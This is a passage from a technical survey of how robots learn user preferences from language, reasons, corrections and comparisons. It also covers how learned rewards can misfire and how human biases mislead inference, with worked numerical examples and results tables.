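| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

In simulation, combining the two sources was clearly better than using either alone. With real people, the differences in error could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the person's actions alone led to slightly fewer wrong robot actions than the combination, so the buttons may have added little.

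Three pizzas provide less evidence than ten, so some of the gap between simulated and real people is unsurprising. The simulated people were also ideal teachers who pressed the correct button after every robot action and chose their own actions according to the model that the robot used to interpret them. In further simulations, the error rose when the robot assumed the wrong β for the person's actions, a mistake that is hard to avoid after a single practice pizza.

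The method also depends on people wanting the robot to act as they would. But a user who carries a mug over the laptop may trust their own hands and still want the robot to go around.

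## Learning from what users say in words

A user who carries their own mug over the laptop but wants the robot to go around it can say so. Words help most when a choice is ambiguous. Suppose the user prefers a run that passes wide of the laptop, but that run is also slower and keeps to the left side of the table. Any of these three differences could explain the choice, and a remark about the laptop identifies which one does. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a comparison yields at most one bit of information. A remark that the user picked from eight equally likely ones yields up to three bits.

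The robot still has to connect the words with something it can measure, and methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### Remarks such as "move farther from the laptop"

Hirota and colleagues train one neural network to turn a run into a list of numbers, φ, and another to turn a phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. Their training data are pairs of runs, each with a phrase that describes how the second run differs from the first, whether or not anyone would call the change an improvement. For runs A and B, the loss is

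loss = −ln σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training makes the step from A to B point in the same direction as the phrase. In a toy version with two numbers per run, the first might rise with distance from the laptop and the second with speed. If A is (0.2, 0.5), B is (0.6, 0.4) and "move farther from the laptop" is (1, 0), the product is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. With the two runs swapped, the loss would be 0.91.

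If a user later makes this remark about run A, the robot adds the phrase to the run and gets (1.2, 0.5). Using the Bradley-Terry formula, it assumes that the user would prefer this imagined run to A. It also assumes they would prefer it to the runs that other phrases would have produced, such as (0.2, 1.5) for "move faster", because otherwise they would have used one of those phrases instead.

The second assumption can mislead the robot. With a linear reward, it implies that an extra step away from the laptop is always worth more than an extra step in speed. But a user who cares mostly about the laptop will still say "move faster" about a slow run that already stays far from it. Hirota and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, so the value of extra speed can depend on the run, but the network has to learn how from a few remarks.

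They tested the method with ten people and a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each participant commented on 20 runs and, separately, answered 20 comparisons. After every five answers, participants rated the run that the learned reward ranked highest. Overall, these ratings were significantly higher with language. Participants also needed 11.3% less time per answer with language, even though they had to type, and their scores in the final questionnaire were 23.9% higher on average. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, while only six found language convenient.

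The robot picked both the runs and the pairs at random, so a system that chose its comparisons well might narrow the gap. In a further study of ten people, choosing the runs by information gain raised the questionnaire scores for language by 8.3%, but the difference in their ratings of the learned behaviour could be due to chance.

A larger limitation is that the robot understands only remarks about things in its training data. For this kitchen, the researchers collected 321 runs and 496 sentences about speed, the pan and the spoon, so the robot would have no basis for interpreting a remark about a laptop. The remark must also give a direction. From "be careful around that stove", the robot couldn't tell whether to move away, slow down or both.

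### Adding a reason to a choice

A user can also compare runs and say why they prefer one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use these reasons to stop a robot from learning a preference based on coincidence. In their example, a person who wants the larger box always picks a large red one over a small blue one. A reward for redness fits every choice, but it favours the wrong box when a small red one appears beside a large blue one.

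Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a pretrained language model to turn the reason into a direction ψ. It then splits the numbers that describe a run into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Multiplying each part by θ, a list of numbers representing the task description, gives two partial rewards that add up to the total. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the choice, and the stricter of two versions also penalizes any difference between the remainders.

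For example, let the first number describe distance from the laptop and the second how far left the arm goes. The chosen run is (0.8, 0.6), the rejected run is (0.2, 0.1), and θ is (1, 1). An ordinary learner compares total rewards of 1.4 and 0.3, so it gives the user's choice a probability of 75%, partly because the chosen run went left. If the user's reason is distance from the laptop, ReCouPLe compares only 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 65%. It also penalizes the 0.5 gap between the remainders, so training gradually removes the reward for going left.

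Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward ranked two runs correctly:

| What the robot observes | Tasks in training | Comparisons only | With reasons, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and other readings | 2 | 71.0% | 88.0% |
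| Positions and other readings | 4 | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Camera images | 2 | 42.0% | 84.7% |
| Camera images | 4 | 70.5% | 98.5% |

Reasons made the largest difference with camera images, where colour is easy to pick up. They made almost no difference with position readings and four tasks. The larger cube was red in two of those tasks and blue in the other two, so the comparisons alone showed that colour was a poor guide. Leaving out the reason for three quarters of the pairs lowered accuracy only from 82% to 78% in the task of picking up a cube. But a computer generated all the answers and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always the true one.

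In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare simulated off-road drives and tick tags to give their reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward network learns to predict the tags as well as the choices. This ties the reward to the reasons more loosely than ReCouPLe does, because the network has to represent the reasons somewhere but its reward doesn't have to depend on them.

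They trained the network on 350 comparisons with four versions of the loss, added the learned reward to a hand-written one, and trained driving policies on the sum. Three people then judged pairs of drives without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results when the learned reward had the higher of two weights:

| What the loss included | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by the judges |
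|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and a penalty on large or uneven rewards | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons greatly improved the judges' ratings of the simplest version. But the penalty, which requires nothing from the user, did at least as well on its own, and adding reasons to it brought no clear benefit. With the lower weight, the judges again rated the last two versions about equally.

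### Letting people name what they compare

Sometimes a user can't say which of two runs is better overall. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving toast to a plate. In one run it uses its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. The paper's method lets people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or care, and choose the better run on each.

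A single network scores a run for any quality that someone names. Because it starts from a pretrained vision-language model, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar. The loss for a pair of runs adds up a Bradley-Terry loss for each quality l:

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(winner | l) − r(loser | l))

Suppose a user prefers a fast coffee delivery for speed and a slow one for care. If the network scores the fast run 2 for speed and 0 for care, and the slow run 1 for each, the preferred run scores 1 point higher in both comparisons and the loss is 0.63. A network with only one overall score couldn't satisfy both answers, so it would do best by scoring the runs equally, for a loss of 1.39.

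The policy doesn't maximize a sum of these scores. Instead, it learns to reproduce the actions in recorded runs, given the run's score for each of K chosen qualities:

loss = −Σ ln π(a | s, l₁, r(τ | l₁), …, l_K, r(τ | l_K))

Here τ is the whole run, and the sum covers all its steps. The policy therefore learns how a fast, careless run differs from a slow, careful one. The user can later request a different combination of scores without retraining. The system can also repeat the process, with people judging the new policy's runs.

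Torne and colleagues tested the method with a real Franka arm on four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. It beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 runs per method in each task. Robots that learned only from success or failure often put the plates in the right place but dropped them.

The results in simulation were more mixed. In a task of putting two objects into containers in the right order, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a robot that learned from overall preferences, a difference that could be due to chance. The other task was to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast runs to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. The new policy combined the speed of the first with the destination of the second, and reached the right peg faster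 than any demonstration had. The same policy went to the left peg when the researchers requested it. On the real arm, they could choose among three bowls in the same way.

In the toast task, people used 41 different labels and gave about five judgements per pair. Each judgement was about 50% faster to collect than an overall comparison, because people watched the two runs once and then judged them several times, but a whole pair took longer. People's labels also changed as the robot improved. In the shorts task, the labels first covered whether each fold had happened, and later covered wrinkles and alignment.

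Separate judgements about speed and care don't show how much speed a user would give up for a more careful run. Somebody still has to choose which scores to request. If they ask for the highest speed and the greatest care, the data may contain no such run for the policy to learn from.

### Changing the list of features

In the methods above, words help the robot score runs. FLEX, which researchers from MIT and New York University presented in November 2026, instead uses words to edit the list of features that the robot considers. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes three edits. After a remark such as "don't spill on my laptop", a language model checks whether the existing features cover it and, if not, writes code for a new one, such as distance to the laptop. It then guesses the purpose of the remark and may replace a feature with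 a broader one, such as distance to anything electronic. Finally, it removes features that it considers irrelevant.

The user's words determine which features count in the reward. The robot learns the weights of those features separately, from demonstrations, using maximum entropy IRL.

The paper illustrates the edits with a coffee-carrying arm and a user who wants it to avoid all electronics:

| Scene | What the user says | Edit |
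|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add distance to the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add distance to the laptop |
| The bowl is right by the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Remove the bowl |
| A phone is right by the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| A phone but no laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Replace the laptop with all electronics |

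In the fourth scene, the arm avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. Until someone takes the laptop away, the user can't tell that the arm hasn't learned to avoid the phone itself. The language model can also generalize sooner. In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, an account for MIT, Chu (2026) describes the arm avoiding a nearby phone after a remark about the laptop alone. Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explains in the article that language models were trained on many stories of liquids ruining devices.

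Chu describes the scenarios as simulated. The first tests used a small grid and scored routes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Across seven kinds of faulty feature list, FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. When the list needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features, 0.83 for one that could only remove them, and 0.78 for a language model that rewrote the list in one go.

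The researchers also tested each edit separately in 105 trials. The language model made the wrong decision in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalizing and 3.8% for removing. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would cause at least one wrong edit, though some wrong edits wouldn't change the route.

Twelve people then typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the add-only and remove-only methods, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. Nobody has yet used FLEX to correct a physical robot while it moves.

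### Users with paralysis

Some people can't push a robot's arm, and long sessions of comparisons exhaust them. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave near them. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching objects, then gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Each person used three methods:

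| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Spoken or typed comments | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Comparisons | 30 min, the limit | About 41 of 153 pairs |

Comments were much less tiring than comparisons and could be as short as four words. But the comparison method aimed to cover every pair. A method that chose informative questions would probably have needed far fewer comparisons, so the study doesn't show that comparisons must take this long. The questionnaire was faster than commenting and about as easy, although someone has to write new questions for each task.

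To turn the comments into rules, a language model first sorts them into physical and psychological needs, using a framework from occupational therapy. For example, it might conclude from "I don't like it on my left side" that the robot should normally keep a medium distance but stay farther away when approaching the user's side. It then writes these conclusions as a series of yes-or-no questions that determine each setting. In pilot tests, skipping the first step led to serious logical errors.

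The system generates ten sets of rules, and a second language model picks the one with the fewest structural faults, such as a question that tests two conditions at once. This step doesn't test whether the rules reflect what the user meant, so Shankar and colleagues had people check that. Two experts confirmed that the rules correctly represented all 42 preferences the model had inferred. Three occupational therapists reviewed the rules for safety and for agreement with the comments, and the participants reviewed their own rules. Both groups were largely satisfied, but no robot has yet acted on the rules.

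### When a language model's guess overrules the user

A language model's guess about what a user means saves the user effort if their preferences are common. *Masked IRL* (2025), for example, uses such guesses to fill in vague instructions. The guess is most likely to be wrong for users with unusual preferences. Suppose a user wants the arm to avoid a borrowed laptop but doesn't mind it passing over their old, waterproof phone. If FLEX replaces distance to the laptop with distance to electronics, the two devices share one weight. No value of that weight will make the robot avoid only the laptop, however many times the user demonstrates the short route over the phone. The user has to notice the problem and make another remark, which the language model has to interpret correctly.

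The robot could instead treat the guess as a prior, which the user's behaviour could outweigh. It would keep separate features for the laptop and the phone, and might start with a 90% probability that a user who protects one also wants to protect the other. If a demonstration that passes over the phone is nine times as likely from a user who doesn't mind as from one who does, one demonstration lowers this probability to 50% and a second lowers it to 10%. FLEX doesn't allow this, because it adopts the language model's edited list as it stands.

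The tests of FLEX couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers told participants which preferences to have, and chose ones that most people share: keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable objects and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. They acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

A robot can also miss the user's intent in other ways. When FLEX removes features that seem irrelevant to the user's remarks, it may drop something the user cares about but hasn't mentioned. It also doesn't account for how much a feature matters, so it can't learn a larger weight from "stay even further away from the laptop". *GIFT* (2026) infers the purpose behind demonstrations and applies it to new objects. It reports that how broadly language models define that purpose varies unpredictably, and the method applies its inference even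 when that inference is uncertain.

ReCouPLe has a related weakness, although the user supplies the reason. If someone picks the wide route because of the laptop but says the route looked smoother, the method attributes the choice to smoothness and suppresses the true cause. Hwang and colleagues assume that the reasons users give are reliable, but people may not explain their own choices accurately.

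One safeguard is to show users how the robot has interpreted their comments, as Shankar and colleagues did. The occupational therapists in their study would have liked the system to adjust some settings based on a person's diagnosis, before the person had commented. That could save people with severe fatigue some effort, but it would also leave them more of the robot's guesses to correct. Wrong guesses could be easier to catch if the robot explained its uncertainty in words.

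The robot then has to remember the correction. *CarryOn* (2026) describes an assistant that stores preferences from one conversation to the next. After users revised how they wanted a sandwich made, the assistant followed the new preference in 20 of 24 subtasks.

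## Turning a learned reward into robot behaviour, for one user or many

A learned reward function only scores behaviour. The robot still has to find behaviour that scores well, by planning or by reinforcement learning, and the choice between them depends mainly on how many physical trials it can feasibly run.

### Planning or practice

A planner uses a model of how the arm moves to score many candidate paths before the arm moves. This suits the coffee task because engineers know the arm's geometry and can measure where the laptop is. If the reward weights change, the robot plans again, as the arm built by Bajcsy and colleagues did in the middle of a push. Planning works badly when nobody has a good model of what will happen, such as how a shirt will crumple when a gripper lifts it.

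Reinforcement learning uses practice instead of the model. On-policy algorithms learn only from runs of the current policy and discard them after each update, so they need many runs. A simulator can supply them, but a real arm usually can't. At 20 steps a second, a million steps would take an arm 14 hours, and someone would have to refill the cup after every spill. A simulator is also a kind of model and can be inaccurate, so a policy that keeps coffee in the cup in simulation may still spill it on a real arm.

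Off-policy algorithms store old runs and learn from them repeatedly, which makes practice on real robots feasible, though still slow. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites QT-Opt, an off-policy system that learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps. If each grasp took ten seconds, one arm would need about 67 days of non-stop work to perform that many.

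### PEBBLE: reusing old experience

Off-policy learning reuses stored steps along with their rewards. This causes problems when the reward is learned from people, because it changes as they answer more questions. An early reward might give +0.5 for a step that passes over the laptop, and later answers might lower that to −1. The step is still stored with +0.5, so the policy keeps learning from an outdated reward. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using on-policy algorithms, which need more practice.

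Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a simple remedy: whenever the reward model changes, their system recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. They also improved the first questions. An untrained policy moves at random, so a person comparing two early clips has little to judge. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps of exploration without human feedback, during which the robot earns more for reaching unfamiliar states:

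exploration reward = ln(distance to the k-th nearest state visited so far)

An arm trained this way would sweep the cup across much of the table, and the user could compare a path over the laptop with a path beside it. Yu and colleagues describe other exploration rewards, such as one for reaching situations the robot predicts badly.

With 1,400 computer-generated answers per task, PEBBLE did as well on three simulated walking and running tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The older on-policy method didn't match its own true-reward version. Lee and colleagues tested each part of PEBBLE on the four-legged robot task, where relabelling improved performance greatly and exploration improved it further.

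The researchers also gave some of the feedback themselves, teaching a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the 2017 study. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. They used 200 answers to teach it to walk on both. PEBBLE greatly reduced the amount of human feedback needed, but all of these robots were simulated.

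### π∗0.6: learning from outcomes and corrections

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. These models learn mostly by imitation, so they copy their demonstrators' slowness and mistakes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence had such a model learn from its own practice as well.

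The reward is simple. A person marks each run as a success or a failure, and the robot loses 1 point per step and a large number of points for failing. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the points still to come. Training then checks whether each stretch of movement went better than predicted:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose V is −60 when the arm picks up a cup, which is a prediction of 60 more steps. If V is −45 ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of that prediction. If V is −55 instead, the advantage is −5.

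The system attaches the text "Advantage: positive" to actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, given their labels. In use, it always receives the positive label. Failed runs are still useful because the policy learns from them which actions go with the negative label.

Operators can also take over during a run, and the system labels everything they do as positive, so the policy learns even their accidental changes, such as a tilted cup.

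Amin and colleagues tested the method on two-armed robots. These are three of their tests, each with two rounds of practice:

| Task | Practice per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 runs | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 runs, plus 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 runs | 97% success |

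On the hardest tasks (making espresso and folding varied laundry), practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. Two standard reinforcement learning methods produced far smaller gains from the same data on the T-shirt and shorts task.

The collar test, which comes closest to teaching a preference, took 1,200 runs for one preference about one shirt, and people had to judge the runs and reset the scene. A manufacturer could do this for a preference that most customers share, but a household could not do it for its own preferences.

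### Preferences without a separate reward

Several methods published in 2026 train the policy on preferences directly. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models. It takes pairs of actions from the same state, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the policy π with a fixed reference policy, usually an earlier copy of itself. The change in an action's probability serves as its reward:

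r(a) = λ × ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy in place of the reward network, and λ sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can fall even if the policy becomes less likely to take the preferred action. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, add a penalty for each of the two actions:

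penalty = −½ × (ln σ(r) + ln σ(−r))

It is smallest when the action's probability hasn't changed. Here is the effect for a user who prefers a detour to the straight line, with λ = 1:

| Policy | Detour | Straight line | Anything else | DPO loss | Loss with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Intended result | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| Unwanted result | 10% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0.12 | 2.32 |

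With DPO alone, the last policy has the lowest loss, though it mostly takes actions that nobody has compared. With the penalties, the intended policy has the lowest loss. Wu and colleagues also train the policy to imitate the preferred actions.

Their pairs come from corrections. When an operator sees a mistake, the robot rewinds to just before it, and a headset shows the operator the earlier camera image so they can put the objects back. The operator then demonstrates the right movement from the same starting point. On four two-armed tasks, such as capping a pen and inserting a USB plug, this method had the highest success rate of the five compared, including the advantage labelling from π∗0.6. All five started from the same imitation-trained policy, so the experiment compared training methods and did not test the full π∗0.6 system.

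The operator's corrections mostly teach skill. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, aim instead to change how a robot does a task it can already do. In each round, the robot performs the task 30 to 50 times and the user picks the best 40% of runs. The system learns two versions of the policy, p⁺ from the chosen runs and p from all successful runs so far, and exaggerates the difference between them:

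new probability ∝ p × (p⁺ / p)^w

Suppose the arm carries the cup high in 10% of runs. The user picks all of these and some others, and the high runs make up 25% of those chosen. With w = 2, the new policy carries the cup high 50% of the time. Some of its runs may go higher than any before, and the user can pick those in the next round.

On a real arm moving a cube, three rounds totalling 150 runs raised the maximum carrying height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In a separate test, 150 runs cut the time per task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds, but stronger steering lowered it by 20% to 30% in simulation. In one of three simulated comparisons, a method that learned a reward first produced a larger detour and succeeded more often, though it used about twice as much practice. Each test had a single measurable aim, such as height or speed, whereas a user with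 coffee near a laptop has to balance several aims.

Some preference pairs don't need a person. *NeurRAFT* (2026) describes a motion planner for robot arms that generates its own paths and learns to prefer those that leave more room around obstacles. This helps prevent collisions, but the planner can't learn this way how much extra room a particular user wants around a laptop.

Without a separate reward, the user's preference exists only inside the policy. Engineers can't give it to a planner or use it to train a different robot arm. They also have no reward to test before the robot acts, although such a test can be misleading.

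### How optimization exposes errors in the reward

The usual test of a learned reward is whether it predicts human choices between runs that it hasn't been trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward can pass this test and still produce terrible behaviour. They trained rewards for three simulated tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, then ran reinforcement learning on the results:

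| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning worked as it should, but the learned reward wrongly rated the resulting behaviour above that of the good policy. In the feeding task, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward, while the good policy averaged only 124.

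In nearly all the training runs, the feeding robot approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward came to favour moving in that direction rather than being close to the mouth. As a result, the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and sometimes behind it. Similarly, an arm that had learned to go left because the laptop was always on the right could carry the cup off the edge of the table.

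In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed had been slightly higher in good runs, so the learned reward included a small bonus for it. The bonus made little difference to the comparisons, but when the robot spun, its joints moved far faster than in the training data, and the bonus outweighed the rest of the reward.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. It differs from a related problem in which the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right, and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

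Tien and colleagues also looked for conditions that make reward confusion worse. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, helped greatly in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading measurement there was the position of the spoon, which the reward needs. Leaving out relevant measurements did far more harm. When the reward model had no measurements of the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it also lacked those measurements.

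Mistakes in the comparisons also made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. One reward that predicted 99.5% of choices led to worse behaviour than another that predicted 98.5%. Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalizing the policy for leaving the situations covered by the comparisons, but the penalty they used made performance worse.

All the comparisons in the main experiments were collected before the policy was trained. In the loops used by Christiano and colleagues and by PEBBLE, people also judge clips of the policy as it learns, so they could reject the spinning as soon as it appeared. Accuracy on old comparisons is weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximize, so someone should also watch what the trained policy does.

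### When users disagree

Even a reward that fits its data perfectly can be wrong for many of the people who supplied that data. Suppose 70% of users always prefer the detour around the laptop and 30% always prefer the straight line. A Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's answers gives the detour a reward ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than the straight line's. A policy that maximizes this reward takes the detour every time, so the minority never get what they want. The model would learn the same reward if all users preferred the detour but answered wrongly 30% of the time.

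A shared reward can also fail every user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated users who wanted a robot in a maze to go to different places. The shared reward averaged their preferences, and the robot trained on it went to a place none of them wanted.

Training a separate policy for each user avoids this, but every user then has to give enough feedback to train one. Safety checks are another obstacle. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that medical leg exoskeletons in the United States must undergo software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating these steps for every wearer's policy would be impractical.

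### One policy that adapts to each user

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from Poddar and colleagues, trains a single policy that takes a description of the user as an input. An encoder network produces this description, a short list of numbers called z, from a few of the user's comparisons and estimates how uncertain those numbers are. VPL learns a reward that depends on both the state and z, and otherwise fits it with the Bradley-Terry model as usual.

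Nobody has to define what the numbers in z mean, whereas users steer the policies described earlier by naming qualities such as speed. The encoder and the reward are learned together from many people's comparisons. After a new user answers a few questions, the policy adapts to them without further training.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so it can vary widely between users, which makes it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the reward of a state with the probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer that state to others in the data.

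In simulations, VPL put a box or a bowl where the user wanted it more often than methods that learned one reward for everyone. Choosing its questions by information gain halved the number it needed. But its behaviour can change with every new value of z, so checking the policy for some users doesn't show that it is safe for the next one.

### A small set of policies

Kim and colleagues' method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each. The manufacturer chooses the number of groups, and so the number of policies to check. Users label single clips as good or bad, and the training has three stages:

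1. **Learn how the robot moves.** A network learns to predict how each action changes the robot's state, using everyone's clips but none of their labels. Mistakes in the labels therefore can't affect this stage.
2. **Form the groups.** Each group has its own reward model on top of the shared network. The system assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels, retrains the rewards, and repeats this eight times.
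3. **Train the policies.** An off-policy algorithm trains one policy per group on stored runs, so this stage needs no new practice.

For example, suppose a user has labelled three clips. Group A's reward gives each label a probability of 0.8, and group B's gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.51 and 0.12, so if the groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to group A is 81%.

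A reward learned from a very small group could fit only its members' mistakes. PREC therefore also counts every user outside the group, with a weight of 0.05. If a group has three members out of 30 users, the other 27 together count as much as 1.35 members.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. Thirty simulated users each gave 50 or 100 labels, depending on the robot, and gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, direction and speed. With three or five groups, PREC gave users higher average satisfaction than a single shared policy, separate policies or an adapted version of VPL. It also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. These results mostly held when simulated human errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

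The comparison with VPL is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues had to adapt VPL from preference comparisons to good-or-bad labels, and because 30 users with few labels each give its encoder little to learn from. VPL might do better with data from thousands of users.

The best approach also depends on how much feedback each user gives. In another test with the hopping robot, PREC had much higher average satisfaction than either separate policies or a shared policy when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, separate policies had the highest average. The shared policy served the least satisfied users surprisingly well when labels were scarce, but much worse with 100 to 500 labels per user, when users' disagreements had more influence on the reward.

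| Approach | Policies to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | One | Overrides minorities or averages conflicting preferences |
| One policy per user | As many as there are users | Needs many labels from each user |
| VPL | One, but its behaviour varies with the user | Needs data from many users to learn how they differ |
| PREC | A few, set by the manufacturer | Fits users between groups poorly |

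Nobody has yet tested PREC with real people or physical robots. The simulated users all cared about the same three qualities and differed only in how much weight they gave each one, which probably makes them easier to group than real users. Someone who wants the arm to avoid a borrowed laptop but not their own waterproof phone may not fit any group, and labelling more clips would only switch them from one group's policy to another's.

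## How human error misleads the robot

Collecting more feedback doesn't help if a user makes the same mistake in every answer. Researchers call mistakes that consistently lean one way "bias" and random mistakes "noise".

Suppose the robot repeatedly asks a user to choose between a detour around the laptop and a straight path over it, and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of nine answers is then wrong only 2% of the time. Random errors like these mean the robot has to ask more questions, but it finds the right answer if it asks enough.

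Now suppose the camera angle hides the laptop, so a user who minds about it always picks the straight line because it looks quicker. With each answer, the robot becomes more confident in the wrong reward. If it assumes β = 1 and initially puts the probability that the user minds at 50%, its estimate falls to 35% after one answer, 4% after five and 0.2% after ten.

Adjusting β can't fix this, because β describes how often people err, and the robot also needs the direction of their errors. The underlying problem is misspecification, which means that the robot's model of human behavior doesn't match how people actually behave. A robot whose model accounted for the camera angle would not draw a false conclusion from the same ten answers.

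### The mistakes people make

Slips, such as pressing the wrong key, are the human errors closest to pure noise. A robot can allow for them by assuming that a fixed share of answers is random, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Fatigue can cause both noise and bias. A tired user may choose more carelessly, which lowers β. They may also stop praising good movements or objecting to bad ones, and a robot that treats silence as approval will then learn that the bad movements are acceptable.

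Short-sighted planning causes errors in a consistent direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a person on a small grid with two rewards. If the person plans at most four moves ahead, they may head for the nearer reward because the other is more than four moves away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other. Similarly, a user who guides the cup towards the laptop and swerves at the last moment may seem to like passing close to it.

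False beliefs about the world also produce consistent errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had ten people play a moon-landing game in which the position of the landing pad varied. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were skilled pilots would tend to infer that they wanted to land where they crashed. Hong and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events.

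If people compare clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues found, their comparisons can also mislead a robot that assumes they add up the rewards in each clip.

### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

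The same mistake can make a robot learn the opposite of what a user wants. Suppose a user can't reach far enough to guide the arm around the laptop. They can show only two routes, with laptop totals of 1 and 2, and they choose the first. The robot is unsure whether the laptop weight is −1 or +1, and assumes β = 1:

| Options the robot assumes the user had | Probability that the user likes being near the laptop |
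|---|---|
| The two real ones (totals 1 and 2) | 27% |
| The chosen route and two wide detours (totals 1, 0 and 0) | 79% |
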